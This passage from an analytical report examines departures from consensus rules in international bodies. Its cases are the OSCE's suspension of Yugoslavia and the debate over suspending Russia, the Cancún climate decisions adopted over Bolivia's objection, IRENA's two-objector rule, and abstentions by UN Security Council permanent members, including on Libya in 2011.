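War broke out in Bosnia in April 1992. According to CVCE, Yugoslavia was suspended for attacking Bosnia's independence and territory through the Serbian-controlled Yugoslav army. *The OSCE suspension of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* (Perry, 1998) reports that the senior officials at first agreed only to act without Yugoslavia's consent on matters relating to the crisis, from 12 May until 30 June. Yugoslavia kept its seat and its veto on all other matters.

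Yugoslavia's foreign ministry protested the same day in a statement that its diplomat Dragomir Djokic had circulated at the United Nations. In Djokic (1992), *Letter dated 13 May 1992 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i*, the ministry complained that the CSCE was turning from a forum for dialogue into one for "accusations and punishment". It found this especially painful in Helsinki, where governments had decided in 1975 that Belgrade would host the first follow-up conference. Yet the ministry accepted that the other states had complied strictly with the Prague Document, and wrote that Yugoslavia "could neither accept it nor prevent its adoption". It called the decision a compromise after days of negotiation over Yugoslavia's membership and welcomed that the other states had not excluded the country altogether.

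Eight weeks later, on 8 July, the day before a summit in Helsinki, the senior officials suspended Yugoslavia from the summit and the meetings that followed. (Perry gives 10 July, but CVCE and the Yugoslav government both give 8 July.) Russia, a traditional friend of Serbia, cannot have objected, because an objection would have blocked the decision.

The OSCE counts the July decision as the only use of consensus minus one, whereas Perry regards the May decision as the first. In May the other states took away Yugoslavia's veto on a single subject but still let it take part in the discussion. In July they also took away its right to speak and its veto on matters unrelated to Bosnia.

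Under the July terms, the Yugoslav delegation could not attend meetings or join discussions, but it still received every document and could circulate its own. The other states expected it to keep honouring all its commitments and to pay 0.55% of the budget. This was roughly the reverse of constructive abstention in the EU, since Yugoslavia had no say in decisions but was still bound by its obligations. It paid nothing after 1994, and by August 1998 it owed 13.3 million Austrian schillings, a little under €1 million.

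### How a three-month measure lasted eight years

According to CVCE, the suspension was to apply until 13 October 1992, while OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State* says that states had to review it by that date. Perry lists four meetings at which officials decided to maintain it, in September, November and December 1992 and in August 1993. At the December meeting they agreed to review it "as appropriate", according to the 1997 yearbook of IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg.

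Dropping the fixed date probably made the suspension much harder to end, because it would now continue until everyone agreed to lift it instead of lapsing unless everyone agreed to extend it. By the later 1990s Russia generally favoured bringing Yugoslavia back, but other states did not. Some of the other former Yugoslav republics denied that Serbia and Montenegro had any right to the old Yugoslavia's seat and thought the two should apply together as a new member, as they themselves had applied. Perry expected that a formal debate might produce no consensus either to reaffirm the suspension or to end it, so doing nothing favoured the states that wanted Yugoslavia kept out.

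In a statement to the UN, the Yugoslav government still called the July decision "one-sided and unjust" and complained that it remained in force despite Yugoslavia's efforts (Djokic, 1994, *Statement of the Government of Yugoslavia concerning General Assembly resolution 49/13*).

The two sides also disagreed about who should move first. In September 1992 the CSCE had sent observers to Kosovo, Sandjak and Vojvodina, three regions of Yugoslavia with large minorities. The observers needed Yugoslavia's consent to work there, and in 1993 Yugoslavia let their mandate lapse. The CSCE made their return the basic condition for lifting the suspension. In talks in July 1998 Yugoslav officials argued that other OSCE missions worked in participating states, so Yugoslavia should get its seat back before the observers returned. In August they suggested doing both at once, and the OSCE refused.

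The deadlock ended after Slobodan Milošević fell from power in October 2000, and Yugoslavia rejoined the OSCE on 7 November. Its new president signed the organisation's key documents at a ministerial meeting in Vienna later that month, according to the Nautilus Institute (2011), and the OSCE opened a new mission in the country in January 2001.

### What the suspension achieved and cost

Perry judged in 1998 that the suspension had achieved little, except perhaps to give the OSCE the moral high ground. Belgrade had not significantly changed its behaviour, and fighting had spread to Kosovo. The members were condemning the fighting at meetings from which they had excluded the government most able to stop it, which Perry compared to preaching to the converted.

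Suspension was one of several pressures on Yugoslavia, and a mild one. The UN had separately imposed a trade embargo in May 1992, and that did not quickly end the war either. It is therefore unfair to judge the suspension only by whether Milošević changed course. The override stopped Yugoslavia from blocking the CSCE's statements and decisions on the war, as its drafters intended. Supporters also argued that lifting the suspension before Belgrade had changed its conduct would suggest to other governments that they could ignore their commitments.

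The more specific harm was the loss of the observers. The Prague rule did not let the CSCE send people into Yugoslavia without Belgrade's consent, so its most useful work there depended on Belgrade's goodwill, and the suspension gave Belgrade a grievance to use against that work. The observers might still have had to leave if Yugoslavia had kept its seat. In October 1998, Milošević accepted 2,000 unarmed OSCE verifiers in Kosovo under an agreement with the American envoy Richard Holbrooke that left Yugoslavia's status in the OSCE unresolved.

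Perry recommended letting Yugoslavia apply as a new member. If it then obstructed the others, they could use consensus minus one on matters concerning the region and leave its other rights intact. This would have been a return to the May decision, keeping the override while letting Belgrade's representatives attend meetings again.

### Directing two states to conciliation

The OSCE's second exception to consensus, consensus minus two, dates from December 1992, when CSCE ministers meeting in Stockholm added it to the Valletta Mechanism, a dispute settlement procedure they had adopted the year before. It allows two states in a dispute to be sent to conciliation. This is closer to the Mosul opinion than the Prague rule is, because it sets aside the objections of both parties and requires no wrongdoing by either. But it is much weaker than the League's procedure over Mosul, because the League's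 Council could fix a frontier, whereas a conciliator normally proposes terms that either side may reject.

In *Options for dealing with Russia in the OSCE*, Friesendorf and Wolff (2022) attribute states' failure to use directed conciliation to its complicated and politically contested provisions. Zagorski adds that the rest of the Valletta Mechanism and the OSCE's Court of Conciliation and Arbitration have also lain dormant. Governments that want conciliation can arrange it without an order from the other states, and an order is unlikely to help much if neither side wants conciliation.

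### Why states did not suspend Russia

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 fitted the Prague condition at least as well as Yugoslavia's conduct in Bosnia. The conflict research organisation Crisis Group called it a "glaring violation" of the OSCE's commitment to sovereignty and territorial integrity. Within a week, *Suspend Russia from the OSCE?* (Bloed, 2022) concluded that states could in principle suspend Russia under the 1992 rule, to which Russia had itself consented. But Belarus could block the suspension by refusing to join the consensus, as the paper also noted.

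Dmytro Kuleba, then Ukraine's foreign minister, called for Russia's suspension at an OSCE conference in June 2022. He said that states should create a procedure if no suitable one existed. Diplomats in Vienna pointed out that a new procedure would itself need consensus, according to Liechtenstein (2022), in *Ukraine calls for suspending Russia from the OSCE*. Kuleba repeated the request that December, and Arms Control Association's *OSCE in Crisis Over Russian War on Ukraine* describes the other states as unenthusiastic. A year later the OSCE's chair, Bujar Osmani of North Macedonia, said that the discussions "have been exhausted, at least for now". His legal reason was that 56 of the 57 states would have to consent, and his political reason was that some of them valued the OSCE as a forum for countries that disagree, as Ukrainska Pravda's *OSCE chairman-in-office* (2023) reported.

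The legal obstacle was harder to overcome than it looks. Belarus had let Russian troops invade Ukraine from its territory, so the other states might have tried to suspend Belarus first, but Russia would have objected. Consensus minus one overrides only one state's objection, so two offenders can protect each other. Hungary and Poland did much the same in the EU, where each promised to veto sanctions against the other. A rule that tolerated two objections, like the one at the International Renewable Energy Agency, would defeat a pair of allies but not three.

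Russia might well have had more than one defender. Liechtenstein lists Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan alongside Belarus as allies likely to oppose expulsion. When 45 states set up an expert inquiry into the conduct of the war in 2022, the Central Asian states were among the 12 that did not join them, according to *The OSCE and the War in Ukraine* by the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM). This is only weak evidence of how they would have acted on a suspension, since declining to request an inquiry is a milder step than objecting to one. The prediction about Belarus is stronger, and PISM noted in 2023 that the Russian and Belarusian governments had stressed that they coordinated their positions in the OSCE.

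Even without those allies, the political obstacle might have been enough to prevent Russia's suspension. Western diplomats told Liechtenstein that there was little support for expelling Russia, because most states wanted to keep a place to talk to it. Bloed expected Russia to respond to a suspension by leaving, and Friesendorf and Wolff thought it might. They expected its allies to follow if it did, and thought the OSCE would lose much of its role in the western Balkans if Serbia sided with Russia. Bloed cited Yugoslavia as a warning, and thought it better to criticise a government across the table than to "yell at an empty chair". Friesendorf and Wolff argued that even ritual exchanges of hostile statements help prevent misunderstandings between nuclear powers. Excluding Yugoslavia had put much less at risk, because it was much less important to European security than Russia.

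Dmitry Polyansky, Russia's envoy to the OSCE, has said that the organization has no mechanism for expelling a state and does not even have a charter, according to News.ru's *Полянский объяснил, почему Россию нельзя исключить из ОБСЕ*. He is right that no text provides for expulsion, but the members suspended Yugoslavia, and the OSCE still lists consensus minus one as an exception to its rules.

### The argument over loosening consensus

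Zagorski set out the case against loosening consensus around 2015, after Russia had annexed Crimea. Much of it consists of difficult questions for reformers who want a qualified majority to take practical decisions, such as sending staff to a conflict area. Zagorski asks how many objectors the others could ignore, whether the objectors would have to follow the decision and help pay for it, and whether a majority could send a mission to a state that did not want one. If it could not, Zagorski doubts that majority decisions would add much to what states already do by consensus.

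Zagorski also points to procedures that already work without consensus. Under the Moscow Mechanism of 1991, one state with the support of at least five others can send experts to investigate human rights in another state, whether or not it agrees. Turkmenistan in 2002 and Belarus in 2011 refused to cooperate with such experts. Russia also refused in 2022, after Zagorski wrote, but the experts still published a highly critical report. Schlager argues that even this mechanism depends on consent, because every state accepted it beforehand.

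Zagorski would rather give more freedom to the OSCE's own institutions, such as its election observers and its High Commissioner on National Minorities, which do not need consensus for every action. He also criticises governments, including Russia's, that have tried to rein these institutions in. His remedy is limited because all 57 states must still approve the institutions' budgets and appoint their heads. Russia blocked the 2022 budget, and a state that does this can make it hard to fund election reports that it cannot veto.

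The reformers' best evidence comes from 2022. In March, weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia vetoed an extension of the OSCE's monitoring mission there, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The OSCE in Agony (Part One)*. It then closed the OSCE's other office in the country. Ukraine wanted both to stay. Oleksiy Semeniy, in a collection by the OSCE Network (2022), questions a consensus rule that leaves so few ways of dealing with states that violate basic principles. The Prague rule arguably covered this case, since keeping monitors in Ukraine is a step outside Russia's territory. Using it would have overridden Russia on one subject only, like the decision of May 1992, and would have been much less drastic than suspension, but it would still have needed the consent of Belarus.

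The 90% rule that the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly proposed in 1994 would have overcome a veto by Belarus, though not by a wide margin. With 57 members, it would require 52 votes in favour, so six states could block a decision. Russia, Belarus, Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan could do so together. If any one of the other five sided with the rest of the OSCE instead of Russia, there could be 52 votes in favour, but the decision would also need the backing of states contributing 90% of the budget.

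Schlager doubts that partial reforms would hold. States would probably keep their vetoes on the budget and on admitting members, and a government that lost a vote on something else could use them to retaliate. She also notes that the chair often shelves a proposal as soon as a state threatens to block it, so there may be no formal objection on record. The Parliamentary Assembly has proposed opening the Permanent Council, the OSCE's weekly meeting of ambassadors, to the public, so that governments would at least have to object openly.

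### Budgets and chairs in 2025 and 2026

States have since ended the budget deadlock without changing the rule. They had adopted no regular budget since 2021, and the OSCE had been operating on monthly allotments at that year's level while inflation reduced their value. The United States contributed to the deadlock along with Russia. It wanted deep spending cuts, and at the December 2025 ministerial meeting it threatened to reconsider its participation unless the OSCE reformed, according to Vindobona's *OSCE Ministerial Council in Vienna* (2025).

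In March 2026, under a Swiss chair, all 57 states agreed on a budget about a tenth smaller than that of 2021. The cut eliminated more than a hundred jobs. Vindobona's *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit* (2026) reports that in late November they agreed on €123 million for 2027, with a temporary pay freeze. The states reached consensus even with Russia at war, but it took five years and left the organisation smaller.

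Choosing a chair has been harder. Ministers met in Lugano on 3 and 4 December 2026 with no agreement on who would lead the OSCE from January. Switzerland had proposed a package of future chairs that included Armenia, Austria, Azerbaijan, Cyprus, Georgia and Norway. The Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, warned that "without a chair, the organization is paralyzed", according to Report's *OSCE chairmanship deadlock threatens organization's future, Cassis says* (2026). Polyansky said that Turkey was blocking Cyprus, as quoted in TASS's *OSCE Ministerial meeting to be held in Switzerland’s Lugano* (2026). He has an interest in drawing attention to a quarrel among Western states, though Turkey's long dispute with Cyprus makes his account plausible. If he is right, consensus minus one cannot resolve the deadlock, because objecting to a candidate is not a gross violation of OSCE commitments.

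Ukraine and Russia used the meeting to argue about the rule. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called for reform and accused Russia of paralysing the OSCE's procedures and turning dialogue into blackmail, according to LB.ua's *Сибіга закликав ОБСЄ посилити тиск на Росію та реформувати Організацію* (2026). Russian foreign ministry envoy Grigory Lukyantsev replied in effect that the OSCE "has no future" if NATO and EU countries completely abandon consensus, according to TASS's *West dooms OSCE by shirking principle of consensus*. Russia and Belarus also issued a joint statement on European security, as they have for several years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *OSCE : la Russie et la Biélorussie dénoncent la militarisation de l'Europe* (2026).

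## The Cancún climate agreements of 2010, adopted over Bolivia's objection

In December 2010 the president of a UN climate conference in Cancún, Mexico, declared a package of decisions adopted despite Bolivia's formal objection. Bolivia's main argument was that the emission cuts on offer would let the planet warm dangerously. Nobody accused Bolivia of gross misconduct, as OSCE states had accused Yugoslavia, and no written rule let the others go ahead without it. Bolivia was largely right that the cuts were too small, but blocking the package would probably not have made them larger.

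### A convention without a voting rule

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change dates from 1992 and had 194 parties by 2010, which meet every year as the Conference of the Parties. The convention requires them to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, and they have never done so because they disagree about draft rule 42, which covers voting. At each session they apply the draft rules except rule 42, according to the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its sixteenth session* (2011). They therefore decide by consensus, and any state that prefers this can keep it by refusing to accept a voting rule.

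Consensus was already a contentious issue after the Copenhagen conference of 2009. Leaders of the major economies and representatives of the main negotiating groups had drafted a political agreement there, the Copenhagen Accord, but a few states opposed it, so the conference could only "take note" of it. More than 140 countries later expressed support for it. At the opening in Cancún, Papua New Guinea complained that a minority was holding up progress and asked to allow a vote "when all else fails", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2010). Bolivia replied that Copenhagen had failed because leaders bypassed the multilateral process, and that states should preserve consensus. India and Saudi Arabia also supported keeping consensus. A Mexican diplomat consulted delegations on the question during the conference, without result.

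### The texts and Bolivia's reasons for rejecting them

The Cancún Agreements consisted of decisions under two treaties. The decision under the convention brought countries' voluntary emission pledges, most of them made after Copenhagen, into the formal UN process and set a goal of limiting warming to 2°C. It also created new bodies for technology and adaptation, as well as the Green Climate Fund to help developing countries, and referred to raising $100 billion a year by 2020.

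The other decisions concerned the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, under which industrialised countries had accepted binding targets for 2008 to 2012, averaging 5.2% below their 1990 emissions. Developing countries wanted a second round of binding targets. The text set only the aim of finishing negotiations on them "as soon as possible", early enough to avoid a gap between the two rounds.

Bolivia's UN ambassador, Pablo Solón, argued that the pledges would cut emissions by only 13% to 17% from 1990 levels and lead to 4°C of warming. He also thought the 2°C goal was too weak, because it offered only a 50% chance of stabilising the climate, and nobody would put a child on a plane with a 50% chance of crashing. He compared the pledges to a blank cheque, because the text referred to a list of them in a document that did not yet exist. Raman's *Cancun texts adopted, overriding Bolivia's objections* (2010)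 reports these arguments. It was published by the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries.

Besides its objections about safety, Bolivia wanted talks on patents for clean technology, opposed the World Bank's role as the new fund's interim trustee, and complained that the text did not say who would provide the $100 billion.

### The closing night

The Mexican government issued the final texts on Friday 10 December, the Kyoto text around noon and the convention text around 5 pm. Patricia Espinosa, Mexico's foreign minister and the conference president, presented them at 6 pm and gave delegates three hours to read them. Raman describes them as a package that delegations could take or leave. When the meeting resumed at 9.15 pm, many delegates gave Espinosa a standing ovation. Bolivia objected then, and again when the two groups that had negotiated the texts met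 to forward them.

The parties to the Kyoto Protocol were the first to take a final decision. Solón told them that there was no consensus. Espinosa said that the record would reflect Bolivia's concerns, and brought down her gavel. Solón protested that consensus required that no state explicitly reject a decision, so the meeting could only take note of the text, as the Copenhagen conference had done. Espinosa answered that consensus did not mean unanimity, much less a right of veto, and that she "cannot disregard the position and requests of 193 parties". She was counting every party to the convention except Bolivia, including those that had said nothing and two that had not sent a delegation.

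The Conference of the Parties then took up the convention text. René Orellana, speaking for Bolivia, denied that his country was claiming a veto. He said it had wanted a proper discussion of its proposals, and would have settled for a workshop on patents. Under Solón's definition of consensus, however, Bolivia's opposition would have had the effect of a veto. Espinosa replied that the parties had been discussing these issues for years. The American envoy, Todd Stern, supported her, saying that the practice had been "general agreement rather than consensus". Bolivia objected once more, and Espinosa declared the decision adopted. This was before 3 am, according to live updates from Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2010).

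Espinosa had promised that the record would fully reflect Bolivia's position. The official report of the Conference of the Parties covers it in one paragraph, which records that Bolivia opposed the decision and asked the president to respect the formal mechanisms for consensus. The paragraph leaves out Bolivia's reasons, including its warning about dangerous warming.

Cuba and Ecuador criticised the texts but let them pass, and Norway said after the adoption that many in the room shared Bolivia's concerns but could deal with them later. Brazil said that it did not support a separate decision that night but would not block it. That decision let projects that store carbon dioxide underground earn credits under a Kyoto scheme for funding emission cuts in developing countries, but only after the parties resolved a list of outstanding issues. It also called for rules on storage sites, monitoring,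 safety assessments and liability. Brazil could accept the decision more easily because the parties still had to settle those questions before any project could start, an assurance that Bolivia lacked about the pledges.

### Whether it was consensus

Cancún did not reach consensus as the OSCE and the WTO define it, because a state that was present formally objected. The climate convention does not define the term. Better Climate Governance (2021) argues that a presiding officer determines whether consensus exists from the "sense of the meeting", and that nobody has settled how much agreement consensus requires or which objections defeat it. Espinosa's own test was that everyone must have the right to be heard and to have their views duly considered. Bolivia had been heard over several years of talks, but it had much less opportunity to influence the final texts, which delegates received that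 afternoon and could not realistically amend.

Bolivia had the better argument about the meaning of "consensus", but the ruling stood because the other parties accepted it. India and Saudi Arabia, which had defended consensus two weeks earlier, did not try to stop the adoption. The ruling was also easier to accept because most parties did not regard the conference's decisions as legally binding.

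According to *Dealing with "Consensus" at the UN Climate Talks*, the adoption of the Cancún agreements was the first time the conference had adopted a decision over a party's open and clear objection. Vihma (2011) wrote in *A climate of consensus* that this stretched the concept of consensus further than ever before in the climate talks. Solón warned that "it may be Bolivia tonight, but it could be any country tomorrow", as quoted in Ecolomics International's *Cancun 2010 Analyses*. Two years later, in Doha, the Qatari president gavelled through a package while Russia was trying to object. In 2013 Russia, Belarus and Ukraine responded by holding up one of the convention's negotiating bodies for a whole session, demanding a discussion of how the conference takes decisions. *Unanimity or standing aside* (2023) finds that such improvised rulings get around a single objector but make the process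 less predictable. It favours more use of the idea that a dissenting state can stand aside.

Bolivia threatened legal action after Cancún, according to Climate Action's *Cancun agreement is ecocide says UN ambassador*, but did not challenge the ruling at the International Court of Justice. It stayed in the convention and in 2016 ratified the Paris Agreement, which relies on national pledges much like those Bolivia had condemned in Cancún.

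### Whether Bolivia was right about the risk

Solón's figure of 4°C was towards the upper end of the estimates delegates cited. Cuba said the pledges could lead to warming of between 2.5°C and 5°C. These estimates were uncertain because the pledges ran only to 2020, and most of the warming this century would depend on what governments did afterwards.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an annual comparison of countries' pledges with the agreed temperature goals. Its 2026 edition projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries fully meet their pledges, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). If they also meet their additional net-zero targets, projected warming falls to about 2.1°C. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that the world has already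 warmed by about 1.4°C.

These estimates are well below Solón's figure, but they don't show that he misjudged the 2010 pledges, because governments have since made new ones. Solar and wind power have also grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts since 2015, according to UNEP's summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

His broader claim, that the pledges would not keep warming within safe limits, has held up better. Even the lowest of UNEP's three warming projections exceeds the 2°C goal that Bolivia thought too weak. UNEP now considers it too late to hold warming to 1.5°C without a substantial overshoot. Its best remaining pathway peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C and has only about a 50% chance of bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100, odds that Solón had compared to a doomed flight. That pathway requires emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, while the latest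 pledges would cut them by 11% to 15%.

Solón also distrusted voluntary pledges. The United States has since withdrawn from the Paris Agreement, and UNEP removed the US pledge from its calculations, which is one reason the projection is worse than in 2025. But binding targets also had problems. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and Canada withdrew from it in 2011.

### Whether a veto would have reduced the risk

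The Cancún decisions were a weak attempt to restrict emissions. Countries did not need the conference's permission to emit greenhouse gases, so a successful veto would have left them free to emit as before. The Kyoto targets would still have expired in 2012, the Copenhagen pledges would have remained outside the convention, and the Green Climate Fund would have been delayed.

A veto could have reduced emissions only if it had led to a stronger agreement. Dialogue Earth published a commentary arguing that Bolivia had a point in rejecting a bad deal, since the texts fell short of the convention's aim of preventing dangerous climate change. Governments might also have used the agreements to claim progress and avoid harder commitments. But Bolivia had little to offer the large emitters in return for deeper cuts, and they had already gone a year without a formal agreement. Japan and Russia opposed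 a second round of Kyoto targets, so refusing the text would not have produced one. Some negotiators feared that another failure would push climate talks into informal groups, where Bolivia would probably have had less influence.

A veto would therefore probably not have reduced warming. It might have done so if the conference had been deciding whether to permit more emissions, for example by raising an existing cap.

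### A written rule for two objectors

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), which advises governments on renewable energy, had written its own rule for this problem nearly two years before Cancún. According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA)* (2015), its Assembly decides matters of substance by consensus of the members present. If they cannot reach it, consensus is "considered achieved if no more than 2 Members object". The rule does not require the objectors to have done anything wrong, or the chair to judge whether there is general agreement.

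The two-objector rule covers admitting members, approving reports and settling disputes over projects that members finance themselves. The article also requires consensus for the budget, the work programme and amendments to the statute, but it does not repeat the allowance for objectors, so one member can apparently still block these decisions. If members cannot agree on the agency's headquarters or its director-general, a two-thirds majority decides.

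The Assembly does not appear to be known for overruling objectors in this way. The rule could still have an effect without anyone invoking it, because a government that expects to lose may not object. Under IRENA (2014), such a government can explain its position when the Assembly decides without a vote. Members also give up little by accepting the rule, since IRENA mainly provides analysis and advice and cannot dictate their energy policies.

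Under IRENA's rule, Bolivia would still have lost in Cancún, but it would have known beforehand that it needed two allies. Cuba and Ecuador had both criticised the texts, and if they had also formally objected, the three states could have stopped the agreements. Espinosa did not specify in her ruling how many objections would block a decision, so Cuba and Ecuador could not tell whether joining Bolivia would make any difference.

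## Abstention by permanent members of the UN Security Council

The United Nations Charter appears to require all five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to vote for a resolution on peace and security before the Council can adopt it. But since 1946 the Council has adopted resolutions on which one or more of them abstained. The five accepted this in practice, without amending the Charter. It was easier to accept than the ruling against Bolivia in Cancún, because a permanent member can still block a resolution by voting no. The risk of abstaining became clear in 2011, when Russia and China abstained on a resolution authorising force in Libya and then could neither limit nor end the campaign.

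### How practice changed the meaning of Article 27(3)

Five of the Council's 15 members are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27(3) of the Charter, non-procedural decisions need "an affirmative vote of nine members including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*, recount that at the San Francisco conference of 1945 the future permanent members gave the impression that they would all have to vote in favour, while in private they were still debating what a voluntary abstention should mean.

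In April 1946, during a debate on Franco's Spain, the Soviet delegate said that his negative vote would make adoption impossible, so he abstained instead, and the Council declared the resolution adopted. In August 1947 Britain announced that it would abstain on Indonesia and did not want this to count as a veto. The Council's president, from Syria, replied that the required concurring votes were those of the permanent members who took part in the voting, and no member challenged him. By the end of 1948 each of the five permanent members had abstained on at least one resolution that the Council adopted, so each had a stake in the practice.

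A permanent member's absence caused more controversy than abstention. In 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council over who should hold China's seat, and in its absence the Council adopted resolutions recommending military help for South Korea. The Soviet Union called the resolutions invalid but returned in August, when it could again use its veto.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, approved the practice on abstention in 1971. South Africa had stayed in South West Africa, now Namibia, after the General Assembly ended its mandate to govern the territory, and the Council asked the Court about the legal consequences. Britain and the Soviet Union abstained on that request, so South Africa argued that it was invalid. The Court's *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971) rejected the argument because UN members had generally accepted the practice, and added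 that a permanent member could prevent adoption by voting against. The Court relied on 25 years of consistent conduct, and by that standard a single contested ruling, like the one in Cancún, would carry little weight.

Seven abstentions can still defeat a resolution, whoever casts them, because nine of the Council's fifteen members must vote in favour. In May 2025 a resolution on South Sudan passed with nine votes and six abstentions, according to the UN's list of *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 2025* (2025). No permanent member needs to be among the nine. In 1973 the ten elected members adopted a resolution on a Middle East peace conference, with four permanent members abstaining and China not taking part.

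Article 27(3) also requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on the peaceful settlement of that dispute. The Permanent Court applied the same principle to the Mosul dispute, but Council members have seldom applied it to themselves.

An abstaining member must still carry out a binding decision. Under Article 25 of the Charter, UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions, and the Court held in its Namibia opinion that this includes Council members that voted against them. An EU state that abstains with a formal declaration, by contrast, need not apply the decision. A permanent member can avoid carrying out a resolution only by disputing that it is binding. After the Namibia opinion, Britain and France abstained on a resolution agreeing with it, which passed by 13 votes to none. Hansard's *South West Africa United Nations* records that a British minister,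 Earl Ferrers, then told the House of Lords that the resolution was only a recommendation and bound no government.

### How often permanent members abstain

China and Russia account for most of the abstentions since the Cold War. The table takes its abstention counts from *Non-Consensus Decision-Making in the Security Council* (2014) by Security Council Report, a research organisation in New York that follows the Council. It takes its veto counts from *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2025) by The Procedure of the UN Security Council.

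| Permanent member | Abstentions on adopted resolutions, 1990 to December 2013 | Vetoes, 1990 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 58 | 18 |
| Russia | 40 | 41 |
| United States | 10 | 27 |
| France | 7 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |

The abstentions add up to 115. Two permanent members often abstain on the same resolution, so the number of resolutions is lower, between 58 and 115.

Lynch, who studied China's voting between 1999 and 2009, found that only 5% of the drafts before the Council passed with an abstention by any member. Divided votes have since become much more common. Based on figures in Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2025), the Council was divided on 95 of the 589 resolutions it adopted from 2014 to 2023, on 16 of 46 in 2024, and on 17 of 44 in 2025. These totals include resolutions on which only elected members dissented, so a permanent member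 abstained on at most 128 resolutions over those twelve years. An exact count could be made from the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations Security Council voting data* (2025), which records every member's vote on the 2,803 resolutions adopted by 17 November 2025.

China and Russia abstained together on at least four more resolutions in 2026. Resolutions 2812 and 2826 extended the UN's reporting on Houthi attacks on shipping in the Red Sea. Resolution 2813 extended a UN mission in Yemen for a final two months, according to UN Photo's *Security Council Meets in Situation in Yemen* (2026). On 11 March, their abstentions allowed the Council to condemn Iranian attacks on Gulf states in Resolution 2817. But less than a month later they vetoed a Gulf-led draft on the Strait of Hormuz, as Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Israel & the Middle East 2000-Present* records.

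France and Britain, which have not cast a veto since 1989, abstained on an American resolution in February 2025 that called for a swift end to the war in Ukraine. The text left out Ukraine's territorial integrity, and Russia vetoed two European amendments that would have added it or called for a just peace. Either France or Britain could have vetoed the resolution, but they probably judged that it would do little harm and that a veto would damage relations with Washington when Ukraine depended on American support. Security Council Report says that the resolution had little effect on the war.

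Abstaining also draws less attention than a veto. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto, but not when one abstains. The abstaining member usually explains its vote in the Council, though the sponsors need not answer its concerns.

### Resolution 1973 and the war in Libya

In March 2011 the forces of Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, were advancing on Benghazi, the main rebel-held city. The Arab League asked the Council for a no-fly zone. On 17 March the Council adopted Resolution 1973 with ten votes in favour, one more than it needed. Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained.

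The resolution authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, banned flights over Libya, and tightened an arms embargo and an asset freeze. The authorisation of force was a permission decision, because the Charter otherwise forbids states to attack one another except in self-defence. It allowed willing governments to bomb without obliging others to join them. Every state, including the five that had abstained, had to apply the embargo and the asset freeze.

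Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, complained after the vote that the sponsors had not explained how they would enforce the no-fly zone or limit the use of force. He warned that the text could open the way to a large-scale intervention. China's ambassador, Li Baodong, also said his questions had gone unanswered. He said China opposed the use of force but attached importance to the Arab League's request. A veto would have set both countries against Arab governments while Gaddafi's forces were closing in on a large city. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, China deliberately avoids the veto to distinguish itself from the superpowers, and its abstention on Libya did not signal a change of principles.

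The vote caused a public disagreement in Moscow. Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, compared the resolution to a medieval call for a crusade, and President Dmitry Medvedev, who had approved the abstention, rebuked him.

France, Britain and the United States began air strikes on 19 March and stopped the advance on Benghazi within days. NATO took over command at the end of the month and continued bombing until October, flying about 9,700 strike sorties. Its aircraft hit command centres, including buildings in Gaddafi's compound in Tripoli, and France dropped weapons to rebels in the western mountains. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. On 20 October NATO aircraft struck his convoy, and rebels then captured and killed him.

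Russia and China complained that NATO had used a mandate to protect civilians to overthrow a government. NATO governments replied that civilians remained in danger as long as Gaddafi could order attacks on them, and that the resolution ruled out only a foreign occupation force. The wording was broad, and Churkin's questions show that Russia knew this when it abstained. Still, the later strikes are hard to describe as protecting civilians, since they helped the rebels attack towns loyal to Gaddafi. Robert Gates, the US defence secretary at the time, acknowledged in his memoirs that the Russians felt deceived. A committee of the British House of Commons concluded in 2016 that the intervention had drifted into a policy of regime change.

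Russia and China could not stop the campaign, because Resolution 1973 set no end date for the authorisation and ending it required a new resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could veto. Lawyers call this the reverse veto. Russia could have vetoed the authorisation on 17 March, but it could not use its veto to end it afterwards. On 27 October, a week after Gaddafi's death, the Council voted unanimously to end the mandate from 31 October.

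The states that supplied the aircraft decided how to interpret the mandate, so voting in favour gave governments no more control than abstaining. South Africa voted for the resolution but later accused NATO of pursuing regime change. The Arab League's secretary-general, Amr Moussa, criticised the bombing on its second day.

### Whether Libya led to the vetoes on Syria

On 4 October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a European draft that condemned the Syrian government's repression of protests and raised the possibility of non-military sanctions. Churkin told the Council that it could not consider Syria separately from the experience of Libya. The US ambassador, Susan Rice, dismissed this as a ruse by governments that wanted to sell arms to Syria.

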